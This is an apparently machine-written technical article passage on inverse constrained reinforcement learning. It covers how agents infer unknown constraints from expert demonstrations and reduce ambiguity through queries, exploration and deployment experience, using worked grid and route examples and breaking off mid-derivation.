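# Reducing uncertainty about inferred constraints through exploration, expert queries and updates in deployment

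## Why demonstrations leave several constraints possible

Constraint inference means working out what an agent must not do by watching an expert who already follows the rules. It is part of learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples instead of a written specification. Designers use it when they find the rules hard to write down. For instance, drivers merging onto a motorway leave a larger gap in fast traffic and bad weather than in a slow queue on a dry road, but few could give a formula for the gap.

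An expert's behaviour usually fits more than one constraint. A learner that obeys every candidate constraint avoids actions that are actually allowed, and in a cluttered environment it may find no way to do its task. If it settles on one candidate instead, it risks violating the true constraint. To narrow down the candidates, the learner needs evidence that the original demonstrations don't contain, which it can look for by exploring the environment, asking the expert, or drawing on its own experience in deployment.

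### The decision problem and its inverse

A constraint here means a rule on states, actions or cumulative cost that a policy must satisfy whatever reward it would gain by breaking it, a policy being a way of choosing an action in each state. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward, a cost, and a limit on expected cumulative cost. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent looks for the policy π that solves, apart from a term that favours some randomness,

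$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s, γ discounts later steps, and ε is the limit. With a hard constraint, ε equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, so no trajectory may incur any cost beyond that. A soft constraint sets ε higher and binds only on average. If crossing a forbidden patch costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, an agent that crosses one patch on every tenth trip complies (leaving discounting aside). This matters for inference: under a hard constraint a single expert visit clears a state for good, while under a soft one the expert may simply have spent part of an allowance.

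In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the learner is given the reward and a set of expert trajectories, and must recover the cost or constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal as finding a constraint set which, when added to the unconstrained problem, yields an optimal policy that respects the same rules as the expert. Researchers deliberately make the strong assumption that the reward is known, because if both were unknown, many pairs of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour.

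A penalty in the reward can reproduce the effect of a constraint in one setting but fail to do so when the rewards change. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shortcut worth 10 and a detour worth 9, with an expert who takes the detour. A ban on the shortcut explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for taking it. If the detour's value then falls to 8, the agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, which is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, while the agent with the ban keeps taking the detour.

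### What one demonstration proves

If a constraint is hard and the expert always picks the best permitted course, then whatever the expert did is permitted. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) also uses what the expert passed up. Every trajectory that obeys all the known rules and would have scored better than the demonstration on the expert's objective must break the unknown rule somewhere.

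A small example can illustrate the whole subject. Four routes lead to a goal, and they cross four patches of ground (p1, p2, q and r). The learner does not know whether each patch is permitted. The expert always takes the shortest permitted route, which here has 12 steps.

| Route | Crosses | What the expert's choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | p1 and p2 | at least one of p1 and p2 is forbidden |
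| 10 steps | q | q is forbidden |
| 12 steps | only ground known to be permitted | nothing new about the patches |
| 14 steps | r | nothing about r |

A constraint hypothesis is one candidate for the true constraint. Each of the four patches is either permitted or forbidden, so the learner begins with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 hypotheses. The demonstration shows that q is forbidden, which halves the number to 8. It also rules out the case in which p1 and p2 are both permitted, which leaves 6. The forbidden patches are then {q, p1}, {q, p2} or {q, p1, p2}, each with or without r. These six make up the plausible set, which contains every constraint hypothesis that the evidence has not yet ruled out.

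The two gaps have different causes. The demonstration shows that the 8-step route contains a fault, but not where. It gives no information about r, because an expert in a hurry would have ignored a 14-step route whether or not the rules allowed it. More demonstrations of the same trip would not close either gap.

Chou and colleagues found the first kind of gap in a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there were 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations cut these to 256 when the learner used only the cells the expert had visited, and to 3 when it also used the more efficient routes the expert had not taken. The number stayed at 3 because two cells remained uncertain and no task in that grid had a more efficient route through just one of them, so they were in the same position as p1 and p2.

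A learner gains more from an unsafe route when fewer of its cells could be the reason it is unsafe. If any of the route's T − 2 intermediate cells could be forbidden, the route rules out only the hypotheses in which all of them are safe, or 1 in 2ᵀ⁻². If the route differs from a safe demonstration in one cell, it rules out half. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short pieces of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed. They also prove that if the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, demonstrations can establish as forbidden only the outermost layer of the forbidden region, of thickness Δx, since a trajectory that goes deeper must first pass through that layer. In continuous time the layer shrinks to the boundary.

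### Experts who are less than perfect

The inference weakens quickly when the expert's demonstrations are suboptimal. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration to cost up to a factor 1 + δ more than the best permitted route. Only alternatives whose cost is below the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ are then certainly forbidden. With δ = 0.25 in the running example, the threshold is 12 / 1.25 = 9.6 steps. The 8-step route still falls below it, but the 10-step route does not, so q is uncertain again and the plausible set doubles to 12. For human drivers in a simulator, they instead treated routes below 90 per cent of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe, and let the probability that a route was unsafe fall to zero as its cost approached that of the demonstration.

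*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) models the expert as noisily optimal, choosing among permitted trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. The algorithm searches for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely, which means excluding high-reward trajectories that the expert never took. It rejects any constraint that even one demonstration violates.

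We can apply this model to the four routes, with a reward of −1 per step and equal prior odds on all 16 hypotheses. After one 12-step demonstration, about 88 per cent of the probability lies on the same six hypotheses as before, and the probability that r is forbidden rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. After ten identical demonstrations it reaches 78 per cent. It rises because, under the model of error, an expert would take the 14-step route about one time in eight if it were open, and this one never has. But an expert who never takes a longer route than necessary would make the same ten trips with r permitted. So the learner can infer something about inferior options, but only as far as it trusts its model of expert error.

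Likelihood alone favours forbidding everything the expert did not visit. The common remedy is to prefer minimal constraints, which Liu and colleagues describe as keeping only the state-action pairs critical for explaining the expert. In the running example, this preference returns {q, p1} or {q, p2}, so r changes from forbidden to permitted without any new information about r. A learned constraint's classification of places like r is therefore best read as a convention. Differences among experts are more informative, at least in principle, because another expert may prefer a route that the first has no reason to take. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) handles demonstrations from experts who share constraints but have different, unlabelled preferences, and it draws its candidate constraints from the states that none of them visited.

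### Ways to hold the plausible set

The simplest way to represent the hypotheses consistent with the demonstrations is to list them explicitly. In machine learning, this list is called a version space. Six hypotheses are easy to list, but the number can double with each new patch and becomes infinite in continuous space, where the list has to be compressed. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes forbidden regions as unions of boxes and extracts the consistent parameter values one large box at a time until none remain. The learner can use a list to find what all hypotheses share. In the example, they all forbid q and permit the ground under the 12-step route. That ground belongs to the certified safe set, the states or policies that the current evidence and assumptions establish as permitted. The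 formal counterpart of the list in ICRL theory is the feasible cost set, which also excludes costs that forbid more than necessary.

A posterior distribution attaches a probability to each hypothesis. Chou and colleagues compute one by deleting every hypothesis inconsistent with the demonstrations and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. With a uniform prior, each of the six remaining hypotheses has probability 1/6, so p1 and p2 are each forbidden with probability 2/3, and r with probability 1/2. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a posterior from suboptimal demonstrations and even from disconnected state-action pairs, and point out that a learner can use it to choose what to ask next. Computing a posterior requires choosing a prior, and the probability of 1/2 for r is the same as it was under the prior.

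The third option is a confidence interval around each estimated quantity, such as the cost of a patch or the chance that an action leads to the intended place. Intervals need no prior and narrow as observations accumulate, which suits a learner that is still exploring. But separate intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. If cost 1 means forbidden, p1 and p2 each get the interval from 0 to 1, and the fact that they cannot both be 0 is lost unless the learner stores it elsewhere.

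### The two errors, and passive inference in 2026

An inferred constraint can forbid something that is permitted or allow something that is forbidden. The first error reduces reward and sometimes makes the task impossible. In the example, a learner that forbids all four patches loses nothing while the 12-step route is clear. If that route is blocked, the learner has no route left, although the 14-step route may be permitted. Chou and colleagues argue that this is the normal case for a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the certified region can be tiny or broken into disconnected pieces. The second error leads to a violation, whose severity depends on what the rule protects.

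*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) infers constraints from safe demonstrations alone, without queries or exploration. The reward is known but the dynamics are not, so the method first fits a model of how the system moves. It then takes short windows of expert behaviour, perturbs the actions, and rolls the result forward in the model. If a perturbed rollout earns more than the expert's own actions, counting an estimate of the reward after the window, the method treats the rollout as evidence of a violation and raises the constraint score along it. A second training signal comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Roughly, if the expert could have gained from a small change but did not make it, a constraint must have ruled it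 out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a rollout with higher reward than the expert's must contain a violation if the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the value of what follows are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the selected rollouts against the true constraints in five simulated locomotion tasks. In every task, at least 92 per cent contained a real violation. The proof does not establish where in the rollout the violation lies, and the training signal raises the average score along the whole rollout. On the 8-step route it would raise the scores of p1 and p2 together, and the 14-step route would never be selected.

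The results are good compared with those of earlier offline methods. In four two-dimensional mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (1 is a perfect match) averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on trajectories that may break the constraint. In the locomotion tasks, the new method cut mean violations by between 35 and 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps in a 1,000-step episode, but a two-legged walker with a speed limit still broke its constraint on 74 steps. The final policies, unlike the constraint, were trained using data that may contain violations.

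In an ablation, they switched off one training signal at a time. With the rollouts alone, the learned constraint was too strict and rejected every transition in the test data. The agents mostly stood still, and on two tasks they committed no violations and earned essentially no reward. With the optimality conditions alone, the constraint was too lax, admitting 99 per cent of transitions for the speed-limited robot, where the true constraint admits 77 per cent. The full method's results fell between the two. In all five tasks its constraint admitted fewer transitions than the true one, yet its agents still committed violations, so a constraint can evidently be too strict overall and still too lax in places.

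The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a learned one, violations on a task that limits joint speeds rose from 15 to 89 steps per episode, or to 67 when they also trained the learned reward to match the true reward's gradients. The method also returns a single constraint and doesn't record the alternatives that would have fitted equally well.

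Passive inference is more accurate when the demonstrations provide varied evidence about the constraint. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers a partner's physical limits from earlier joint work. With two arms on mobile bases, the normalised share of wrong entries in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. In a fixed-base version of the task, including the behaviour of the other, unconstrained robot roughly halved the error, because the two are physically coupled and each has to respond to the other's limits.

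### Where new evidence can come from

Exploration means acting in the environment to learn which routes exist, how long they take and where actions lead. It helps identify the constraint indirectly, by checking whether the expert passed up a better route. Suppose the 10-step route has a door that sticks and really takes 13 steps. The expert's detour is then no evidence about q. In the ICRL setting, exploration cannot reveal that r is forbidden, because the learner receives no cost signal when it steps there. Exploration can also do harm, since the agent may enter forbidden areas without noticing.

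An expert's answer can settle such a question directly. The learner can use a label query to ask whether the rules permit a given state, action or trajectory. It can also use a demonstration query to ask the expert to perform a task from a start, to a goal or under conditions that the learner chooses. To distinguish p1 from p2, the learner could choose a start from which the shortest route crosses only p1. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) takes a similar approach in continuous spaces, drawing several possible constraints from a posterior and collecting further demonstrations iteratively. Answers cover only what the learner asked, and they are only as reliable as the expert. They also take up the expert's time, so it matters which of the open patches the agent's future trips will involve.

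Experience in deployment includes sensor readings and people's interventions to stop or correct the agent. In Chou and colleagues' method, a robot plans under its current belief, senses constraint information as it moves, and replans, with no demonstrator present. Of the three sources, only deployment experience reveals without prompting that a rule or obstacle has changed since the demonstrations. But it covers only the agent's own path, so a robot that always takes the 12-step route will learn nothing about r, even in years of service. And if a rule concerns something no sensor registers, such as whose permission was needed, a mistake may go unnoticed until someone complains.

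## Choosing which ambiguity is worth resolving

The six hypotheses that remain after the expert's 12-step trip differ on p1, p2 and r, but an agent that only has to repeat that trip can ignore the differences, because its best permitted plan is the same under all six. Uncertainty about a constraint matters only when the best permitted plan for a trip the agent will make differs between hypotheses.

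### What an answer is worth

Suppose a new task gives the agent two routes, a 6-step route that crosses only p1 and a 10-step detour over permitted ground. If the six hypotheses are equally likely, p1 is permitted with probability 1/3. Without further evidence, a cautious agent takes the detour. A reliable answer about p1 would let it take the short route one time in three, saving 4 steps each time, or 4/3 steps on average. This average saving is the question's decision value, the expected improvement in the policy the agent would choose after one answer.

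An answer about r does not help the agent, because neither route crosses r. Yet an agent that ranked questions by information gain, the expected fall in entropy over the hypotheses, would ask about r first, because that answer provides 1 bit and the answer about p1 only 0.92. An answer about p2 does change the odds on p1. If p2 is permitted, p1 must be forbidden, and if p2 is forbidden, the chance that p1 is permitted rises to 1/2. But an agent that may not risk a violation takes the detour in both cases, so the answer about p2 does not help it either.

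Some agents choose to risk a violation instead of asking a question. Let k be the penalty for a question and L the penalty for a violation, both measured in steps.

| Course | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Take the detour | 10 |
| Gamble on p1 | 6 + (2/3)L |
| Ask about p1, then choose | k + (1/3) × 6 + (2/3) × 10 = k + 8⅔ |

Asking is better than the detour when k is below 4/3, and better than the gamble when k is below (2/3)(L − 4). When L = 5, the gamble is better than the detour, so the agent should ask only if k is below 2/3. When L is 6 or more, the limit is 4/3. Under a hard constraint the agent can't gamble, so only the comparison with the detour matters. More generally, if the short route is permitted with probability p and saves s steps, asking is best when k is below both ps and (1 − p)(L − s). The limit is higher when the agent repeats the trip, because one answer serves every trip.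 Over 30 such trips, a single answer saves a cautious agent 40 steps on average.

### Unknowns that no good plan would touch

When there are many unknowns, working out the value of every possible answer takes a lot of computation, so it helps to discard the irrelevant unknowns first. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) does this for a household robot that has to turn off a switch and doesn't know which objects it may disturb. The robot treats every unknown object as off limits until the user says otherwise. Its quickest path dirties a carpet. The alternatives all require opening a second door, and on the way the robot either moves one of two boxes or walks around them. The room also contains a third box and a third door. No combination of answers about the other objects would make the best plan disturb these two, so the robot never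 needs to ask about them.

The algorithm finds the relevant objects without listing every combination of permissions. It starts by assuming that everything unknown is permitted, finds the best plan and notes which objects that plan disturbs. It then forbids subsets of the noted objects, replans, and adds any objects the new plans disturb, until no new ones turn up. In the example, it ends with four relevant objects: the carpet, two boxes and a door. These have 16 subsets, but the algorithm can skip replanning for 11 of them because a plan it has already found avoids the additional forbidden objects and is therefore still the best.

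If the robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about k objects, it chooses the objects by minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. For each possible question, the robot finds the set of permissions that, if true, would make another question's result better by the largest margin. That margin is the question's maximum regret, and the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. On the new task above, with one question allowed, the maximum regret is 0 steps for asking about p1 and 4 steps for asking about r.

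Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested their search on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a minimax-regret question, as exhaustive search would, but with much less computation. A greedy rule was nearly as good when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It did worse when the relevant carpets far outnumbered those the robot could ask about, and the gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

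These questions improve on a safe plan that the robot already has. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study a robot that has no safe plan and must either find one or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. Suppose one plan disturbs objects 1 and 2, another disturbs objects 1 and 3, and the user permits disturbing object 1 with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about object 1 first takes only 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans. A natural alternative is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about the object in it that the user is most likely to let the robot disturb, here object 2 or 3, but that takes 2.24 questions on average.

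Their method scores each question by its expected progress towards showing either that a safe plan exists or that none does. No safe plan exists if every plan contains a forbidden object. A blocking set is a group of objects that would stop every plan if all of them were forbidden. Here, the minimal blocking sets are object 1 alone and objects 2 and 3 together. A safe plan exists if every minimal blocking set contains a permitted object. A variant that needs more computation estimates how many questions remain after each answer, and it does better when a safe plan is unlikely. If object 1 has a 0.9 chance of being permitted and the others 0.1 each, the variant starts with object 2 and needs 2.09 questions on average, against 2.71 for the simpler score. In grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the optimal sequence of questions, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute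 at 14 carpets.

Both papers assume that the user answers correctly and that permission for one object is independent of permission for another. The second assumption is false for p1 and p2 in the running example, so a robot that relied on it could ask an unnecessary question about them. The 2020 method also does not account for the quality of safe plans, so the robot may choose a slow one and need to ask more questions to improve it.

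### Measuring a constraint only near the best option

A yes-or-no answer about an object settles the question at once, but many constraints are a matter of degree, and the evidence about them is noisy. For example, a car manufacturer choosing among finished controllers can compute each one's travel time, but needs passengers to judge whether the ride is comfortable, and their judgments vary. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) models this choice as a linear bandit, in which a learner repeatedly tries options and sees noisy results that depend linearly on each option's features.

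Each option is a vector x of d features. Its reward θᵀx is known. Its constraint value φᵀx is unknown, and the option is permitted if that value is at most 0. (A different threshold can go into the model as a constant feature.) One trial of an option returns its constraint value plus noise. The learner must find the best permitted option,

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X},\; \phi^\top x \le 0} \theta^\top x ,$$

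in as few trials as possible. The paper first derives a lower bound on that number. If the noise has variance 1 and the learner divides its trials among the options in proportions λ, the expected number N needed to distinguish the problem from the nearest one with a different solution, with error probability at most δ, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; 2\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\Big)\; \max_{x:\;\theta^\top x \,\ge\, \theta^\top x^*} \frac{x^\top A_\lambda^{-1} x}{(\phi^\top x)^2}, \qquad A_\lambda = \sum_x \lambda(x)\, x x^\top .$$

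The numerator measures how uncertain x's constraint value remains under that division of trials. It is small when the learner often tries x or options with similar features. The denominator is the squared distance between x and the constraint boundary, so an option half as far from the boundary takes four times as many trials. With one feature, one option and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 424 trials at a distance of 0.1 and about 1,696 at a distance of 0.05.

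The bound comes from the number of trials the learner needs to tell the true φ from the nearest value that would change the correct answer. The answer changes only if x* becomes forbidden or a forbidden option with a higher reward becomes permitted, so the maximum covers only options whose reward is at least that of x*.

A learner can't use this set directly, because it doesn't know x* in advance. Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), the algorithm Lindner and colleagues propose, replaces it with a set U of options that are still uncertain and possibly best. It works in rounds:

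1. Compute an interval from l(x) to u(x) that contains each option's constraint value with high probability.
2. Classify an option as forbidden if l(x) > 0 and as permitted if u(x) ≤ 0. Let r̄ be the highest reward among the permitted options.
3. Keep in U every option with l(x) ≤ 0 < u(x) and a reward above r̄.
4. If U is empty, stop and return the permitted option with reward r̄.
5. Otherwise choose the proportions λ that make the largest uncertainty xᵀA⁻¹x within U as small as possible, run the trials and return to step 1.

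Five options show how much this leaves out.

| Option | Reward | Interval for the constraint value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 to 0.9 | forbidden |
| B | 8 | −0.3 to 0.4 | uncertain and possibly best |
| C | 6 | −0.5 to −0.1 | permitted, so r̄ = 6 |
| D | 4 | −0.2 to 0.3 | uncertain, but worse than C |
| E | 2 | −0.9 to −0.4 | permitted, but worse than C |

Only B needs more samples. D may or may not be permitted, but the answer doesn't matter while C is available. A rule that sampled the widest interval would rank A and B equally, though more trials of A could only confirm that it is forbidden. If later trials bring B's upper limit down to 0, the learner picks B, and if they raise its lower limit above 0, it picks C. If C's interval ran from −0.5 to 0.1 instead, r̄ would be only 2, and B, C and D would all remain candidates.

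Each round of ACOL is designed to halve the intervals in U, so it takes about four times as many trials as the last if the uncertainty per trial stays the same. ACOL returns the best permitted option with probability at least 1 − δ. Its number of trials matches the worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors. That bound is d divided by the squared distance between the boundary and the option closest to it. ACOL discards the data from earlier rounds to keep its intervals valid. A greedy version, G-ACOL, keeps all its data and tries the most uncertain option in U at each step, but choosing trials in response to earlier results requires wider intervals and weakens the guarantee.

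Lindner and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial problems, taking medians over 30 random seeds. One problem had two options near the boundary, one just inside it and one just outside, and up to d − 1 others that were permitted but worthless. As they added worthless options, uniform sampling and a method that reduces uncertainty about all options equally needed more trials. ACOL needed a roughly constant number, close to that of an oracle that knew φ. All the methods found the right option. Using narrower intervals than the theory requires cut the number of trials by orders of magnitude, still without an error in these tests.

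The driving experiment simulated a three-lane road with a second car and a known reward for keeping a target speed. The unknown constraint combined weights for leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to the other car, among others, and each trial returned only a yes or a no. ACOL needed about 100,000 trials, fewer than the other methods with guarantees. Manually tuned intervals reduced the number to about 1,000 and still gave the correct controller once the intervals were wide enough. At one judgement a minute, 1,000 trials would take a person nearly 17 hours and 100,000 would take about 1,700. The guaranteed version therefore needs too many trials for human feedback of this kind, and the practical version depends on someone choosing a suitable interval width.

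ACOL also violates the constraint while it learns. The next trial in the five-option example runs B, whose constraint value may be as high as 0.4. Lindner and colleagues accept this because their trials are simulated and only the final recommendation has to comply. They compared G-ACOL with a rule that runs only options already known to be permitted. That rule got stuck in every test environment except a one-dimensional environment built so that the permitted options were next to each other, and even there it needed many more trials. ACOL's violations would be unacceptable for a robot on a real road, so the same information would have to come from simulation or from asking about options without running them.

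### Aiming questions at the policy's loss

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward from demonstrations, have reached a similar view of which questions to ask. Inverse reinforcement learning represents a place the expert avoids as having low reward, without a separate constraint. Methods that choose questions by their uncertainty about the expert's actions can waste questions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a grid where every path from the right-hand edge crosses a blue cell. An uncertainty-based method keeps asking for demonstrations near the blue cells. The paper's method, ActiveVaR, moves on to a yellow cell that the robot could avoid, because knowing exactly how bad blue is would not change any path.

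ActiveVaR samples many reward functions from a posterior and computes how much the robot's current best-guess policy would lose under each one, from each starting state. For each state, it then takes a high quantile of those losses, usually the 95th percentile, called the value at risk. The robot asks the expert what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit, so the stopping rule is based directly on how badly the policy might perform.

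In a grid with a barrier, choosing questions at random took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. The advantage was much smaller in grids where almost every state was informative. When the robot showed the user a path and asked which parts were bad, a method based on information gain learned more per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took about 0.01 seconds. In a simulated table-setting task, the estimated bound stayed above the robot's actual worst placement error and tightened as demonstrations came in.

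The value at risk of a starting state covers the whole path from that state, so a large loss there may come from a mistake several steps later, where a question would teach more. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use each state's immediate regret, which is the value lost by taking the learner's action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. Their method, PAC-EIG, classifies these regrets as zero, tolerable or too large, and asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about this classification. Once the learner knows which action is better in a state, it doesn't need to ask how much better.

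The goal is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its loss stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches this goal even with experts who make mistakes, within an expected number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states and actions. The bound is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a nearly optimal expert (β = 4 in their model) and ε = δ = 0.1, their formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. Their experiments on a 100-cell grid with two possible starting points included a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state's regret by how often the policy visits it. This variant reached the same PAC standard, and zero actual loss, within 50 single-action answers. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR or a method that only tries to learn the reward,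 so most of the gain came from giving less weight to states the agent rarely visits.

These methods can be applied to hard constraints if the learner first restricts itself to the certified safe set and measures loss only among the policies that remain. Without that restriction, a policy's loss, like L in the calculation above, puts violations and slow routes on the same scale. If a violation adds little loss, the learner can reach its target loss with a policy that breaks the rule.

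### When the next task is different

The value of asking a question can change from one task to the next. An answer about r was worth nothing on the 6-step task, but it matters if the agent returns to the expert's original trip and finds the 12-step route blocked. Only the 14-step route across r is left, and it is permitted with probability 1/2. If giving up is as bad as taking 30 steps, an answer about r is worth ½ × (30 − 14) = 8 steps, six times as much as the answer about p1 was worth on its task. An answer about p1 is worth nothing on the blocked trip.

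How serious this is depends largely on whether the expert will still be available during deployment. If so, the agent can wait and ask about r only if it meets the obstacle. If the expert answers questions only during training, the agent has to average over the trips it expects to make. If it can ask only one question, and each future trip is either the 6-step task or the blocked one, asking about r is the better choice when more than one trip in seven is blocked. This calculation depends on an accurate forecast of future trips, and forecasts tend to leave out blocked routes.

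Bajgar and colleagues provide some evidence on how serious the drawbacks of a narrow focus are. With two possible starting points, the questions that reduced the policy's loss fastest differed from those that revealed most about the reward. When the agent could start from any cell of an 8 × 8 grid, methods designed for either purpose did about equally well on both. That suggests the conflict fades as the agent's work becomes more varied. But the tests varied only the starting point. The reward, including the goal locations, stayed fixed within each run, so the tests don't show what happens when an agent gets a new purpose.

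Lindner and colleagues changed the simulated car's goal from keeping its speed to pulling over to the right-hand lane. The same constraint worked without adjustment, whereas a penalty in the reward had to be retuned. However, they used the true constraint, not an estimate that ACOL had learned for the first task. ACOL stops as soon as it has identified the best option, even if the constraint values of the others are still very uncertain. In the five-option example, if a new goal raised D's reward from 4 to 9, D would have the highest reward of any option that might be permitted, but its constraint value would be as uncertain as when the learner set it aside.

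## What exploration must estimate before a constraint can be inferred

The agent in the last section could calculate the value of its questions because it already knew how long each route was. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know this, so it can't tell whether the expert gave up any reward. An apparent detour may have been the faster choice, as with the sticking door on the 10-step route, so the agent has to learn where actions lead before it can infer a prohibition.

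### Measuring what the expert gave up

Let Q_r(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. Let V_r(s) be the expected discounted reward from following the expert's policy straight away. The reward advantage of the action is the difference between them:

$$A_r(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s), \qquad Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_r(s') .$$

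Here r is the known reward, γ the discount factor and P(s′|s,a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A positive advantage means the expert passed up a better option. The learner has to estimate P and also needs the expert's policy to calculate V_r.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid small enough to work through by hand. It is two cells wide and five high. The agent starts at the bottom left, reaching the top left pays 10, and γ is 0.7. A hard constraint forbids the middle cell of the left column. The expert climbs one cell, crosses to the right-hand column and returns to the left above the forbidden cell. In the cell where it turns off, it has four actions:

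| Action | Q_r | Advantage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, into the forbidden cell | 4.90 | +2.50 | constraint-violating |
| Right, the expert's choice | 2.40 | 0 | expert-consistent |
| Left, into the wall | 1.68 | −0.72 | non-critical |
| Down, back to the start | 1.18 | −1.22 | non-critical |

These figures assume that every move works. If the move up sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, its advantage is positive only when it succeeds more than about 22 per cent of the time. Below that rate, the expert's detour is the better route, so no constraint is needed to explain it.

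### The feasible cost set

Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build the feasible cost set from this comparison. It contains the cost functions under which the expert's policy is optimal and which forbid no more than is needed to explain it. Let Q_c(s,a) and V_c(s) be the expected discounted costs that correspond to Q_r and V_r. A cost function c belongs to the set if, for every state and action,

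$$Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)\;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ > 0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A_r(s,a) > 0,\\ \le 0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A_r(s,a) \le 0 . \end{cases}$$

The first case covers expert-consistent actions, which all have the same expected cost as the expert's policy. Under a hard constraint, that cost is zero. The second covers constraint-violating actions, which would have earned a higher reward. An optimal expert would have taken them if the rules allowed it, so they must have a higher expected cost than the expert's policy. The third covers non-critical actions, which would not have increased the expert's reward. Any cost on these actions would be consistent with the expert's behaviour, but the preference for minimal constraints means they get no extra cost.

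This characterisation assumes a known reward, finitely many states and actions, and an optimal expert. It also requires either a hard constraint or a soft constraint with a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in a given state. A randomising expert can violate the first condition. In the earlier example, where crossing the patch costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, the expert may cross on a random tenth of its trips. Crossing is then one of the expert's actions, but it costs 1, while the expert's policy costs 0.1 on average.

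Requiring the expert to be deterministic is quite restrictive. When a soft limit binds, the best policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. In a finite problem, deterministic policies can have only finitely many expected costs, so unless one of these happens to equal the limit, the best policy has to randomise. The hard-constraint half of the theory therefore applies much more widely.

Yue and colleagues also give an explicit form for the costs in the set:

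$$c(s,a) = A_r(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + V_c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c(s') .$$

The factor ζ(s,a) converts reward advantage into cost. It is never negative, and it must be positive wherever the advantage is positive. In the grid, with V_c equal to zero everywhere, a ζ of 0.4 gives the move up a cost of 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. For the moves left and down, ζ must be 0 because a positive ζ would make their costs negative.

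The remaining two terms form a cost-shaping term, which moves cost between the steps of a path. For example, it can replace a cost of 1 on one step with a cost of 1/γ on the next without changing the discounted total. If the expert can avoid all cost from every state, V_c is zero and the shaping term disappears. The term matters when the constraint is soft or when cost is unavoidable from some states.

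### How estimation errors reach the cost

The explicit form also shows how far wrong the inferred cost can be. Let hats mark estimates, and take any cost c in the true feasible set. Keeping the same ζ and V_c but inserting the estimated transitions and advantage gives another cost, ĉ. Subtracting one formula from the other yields the bound

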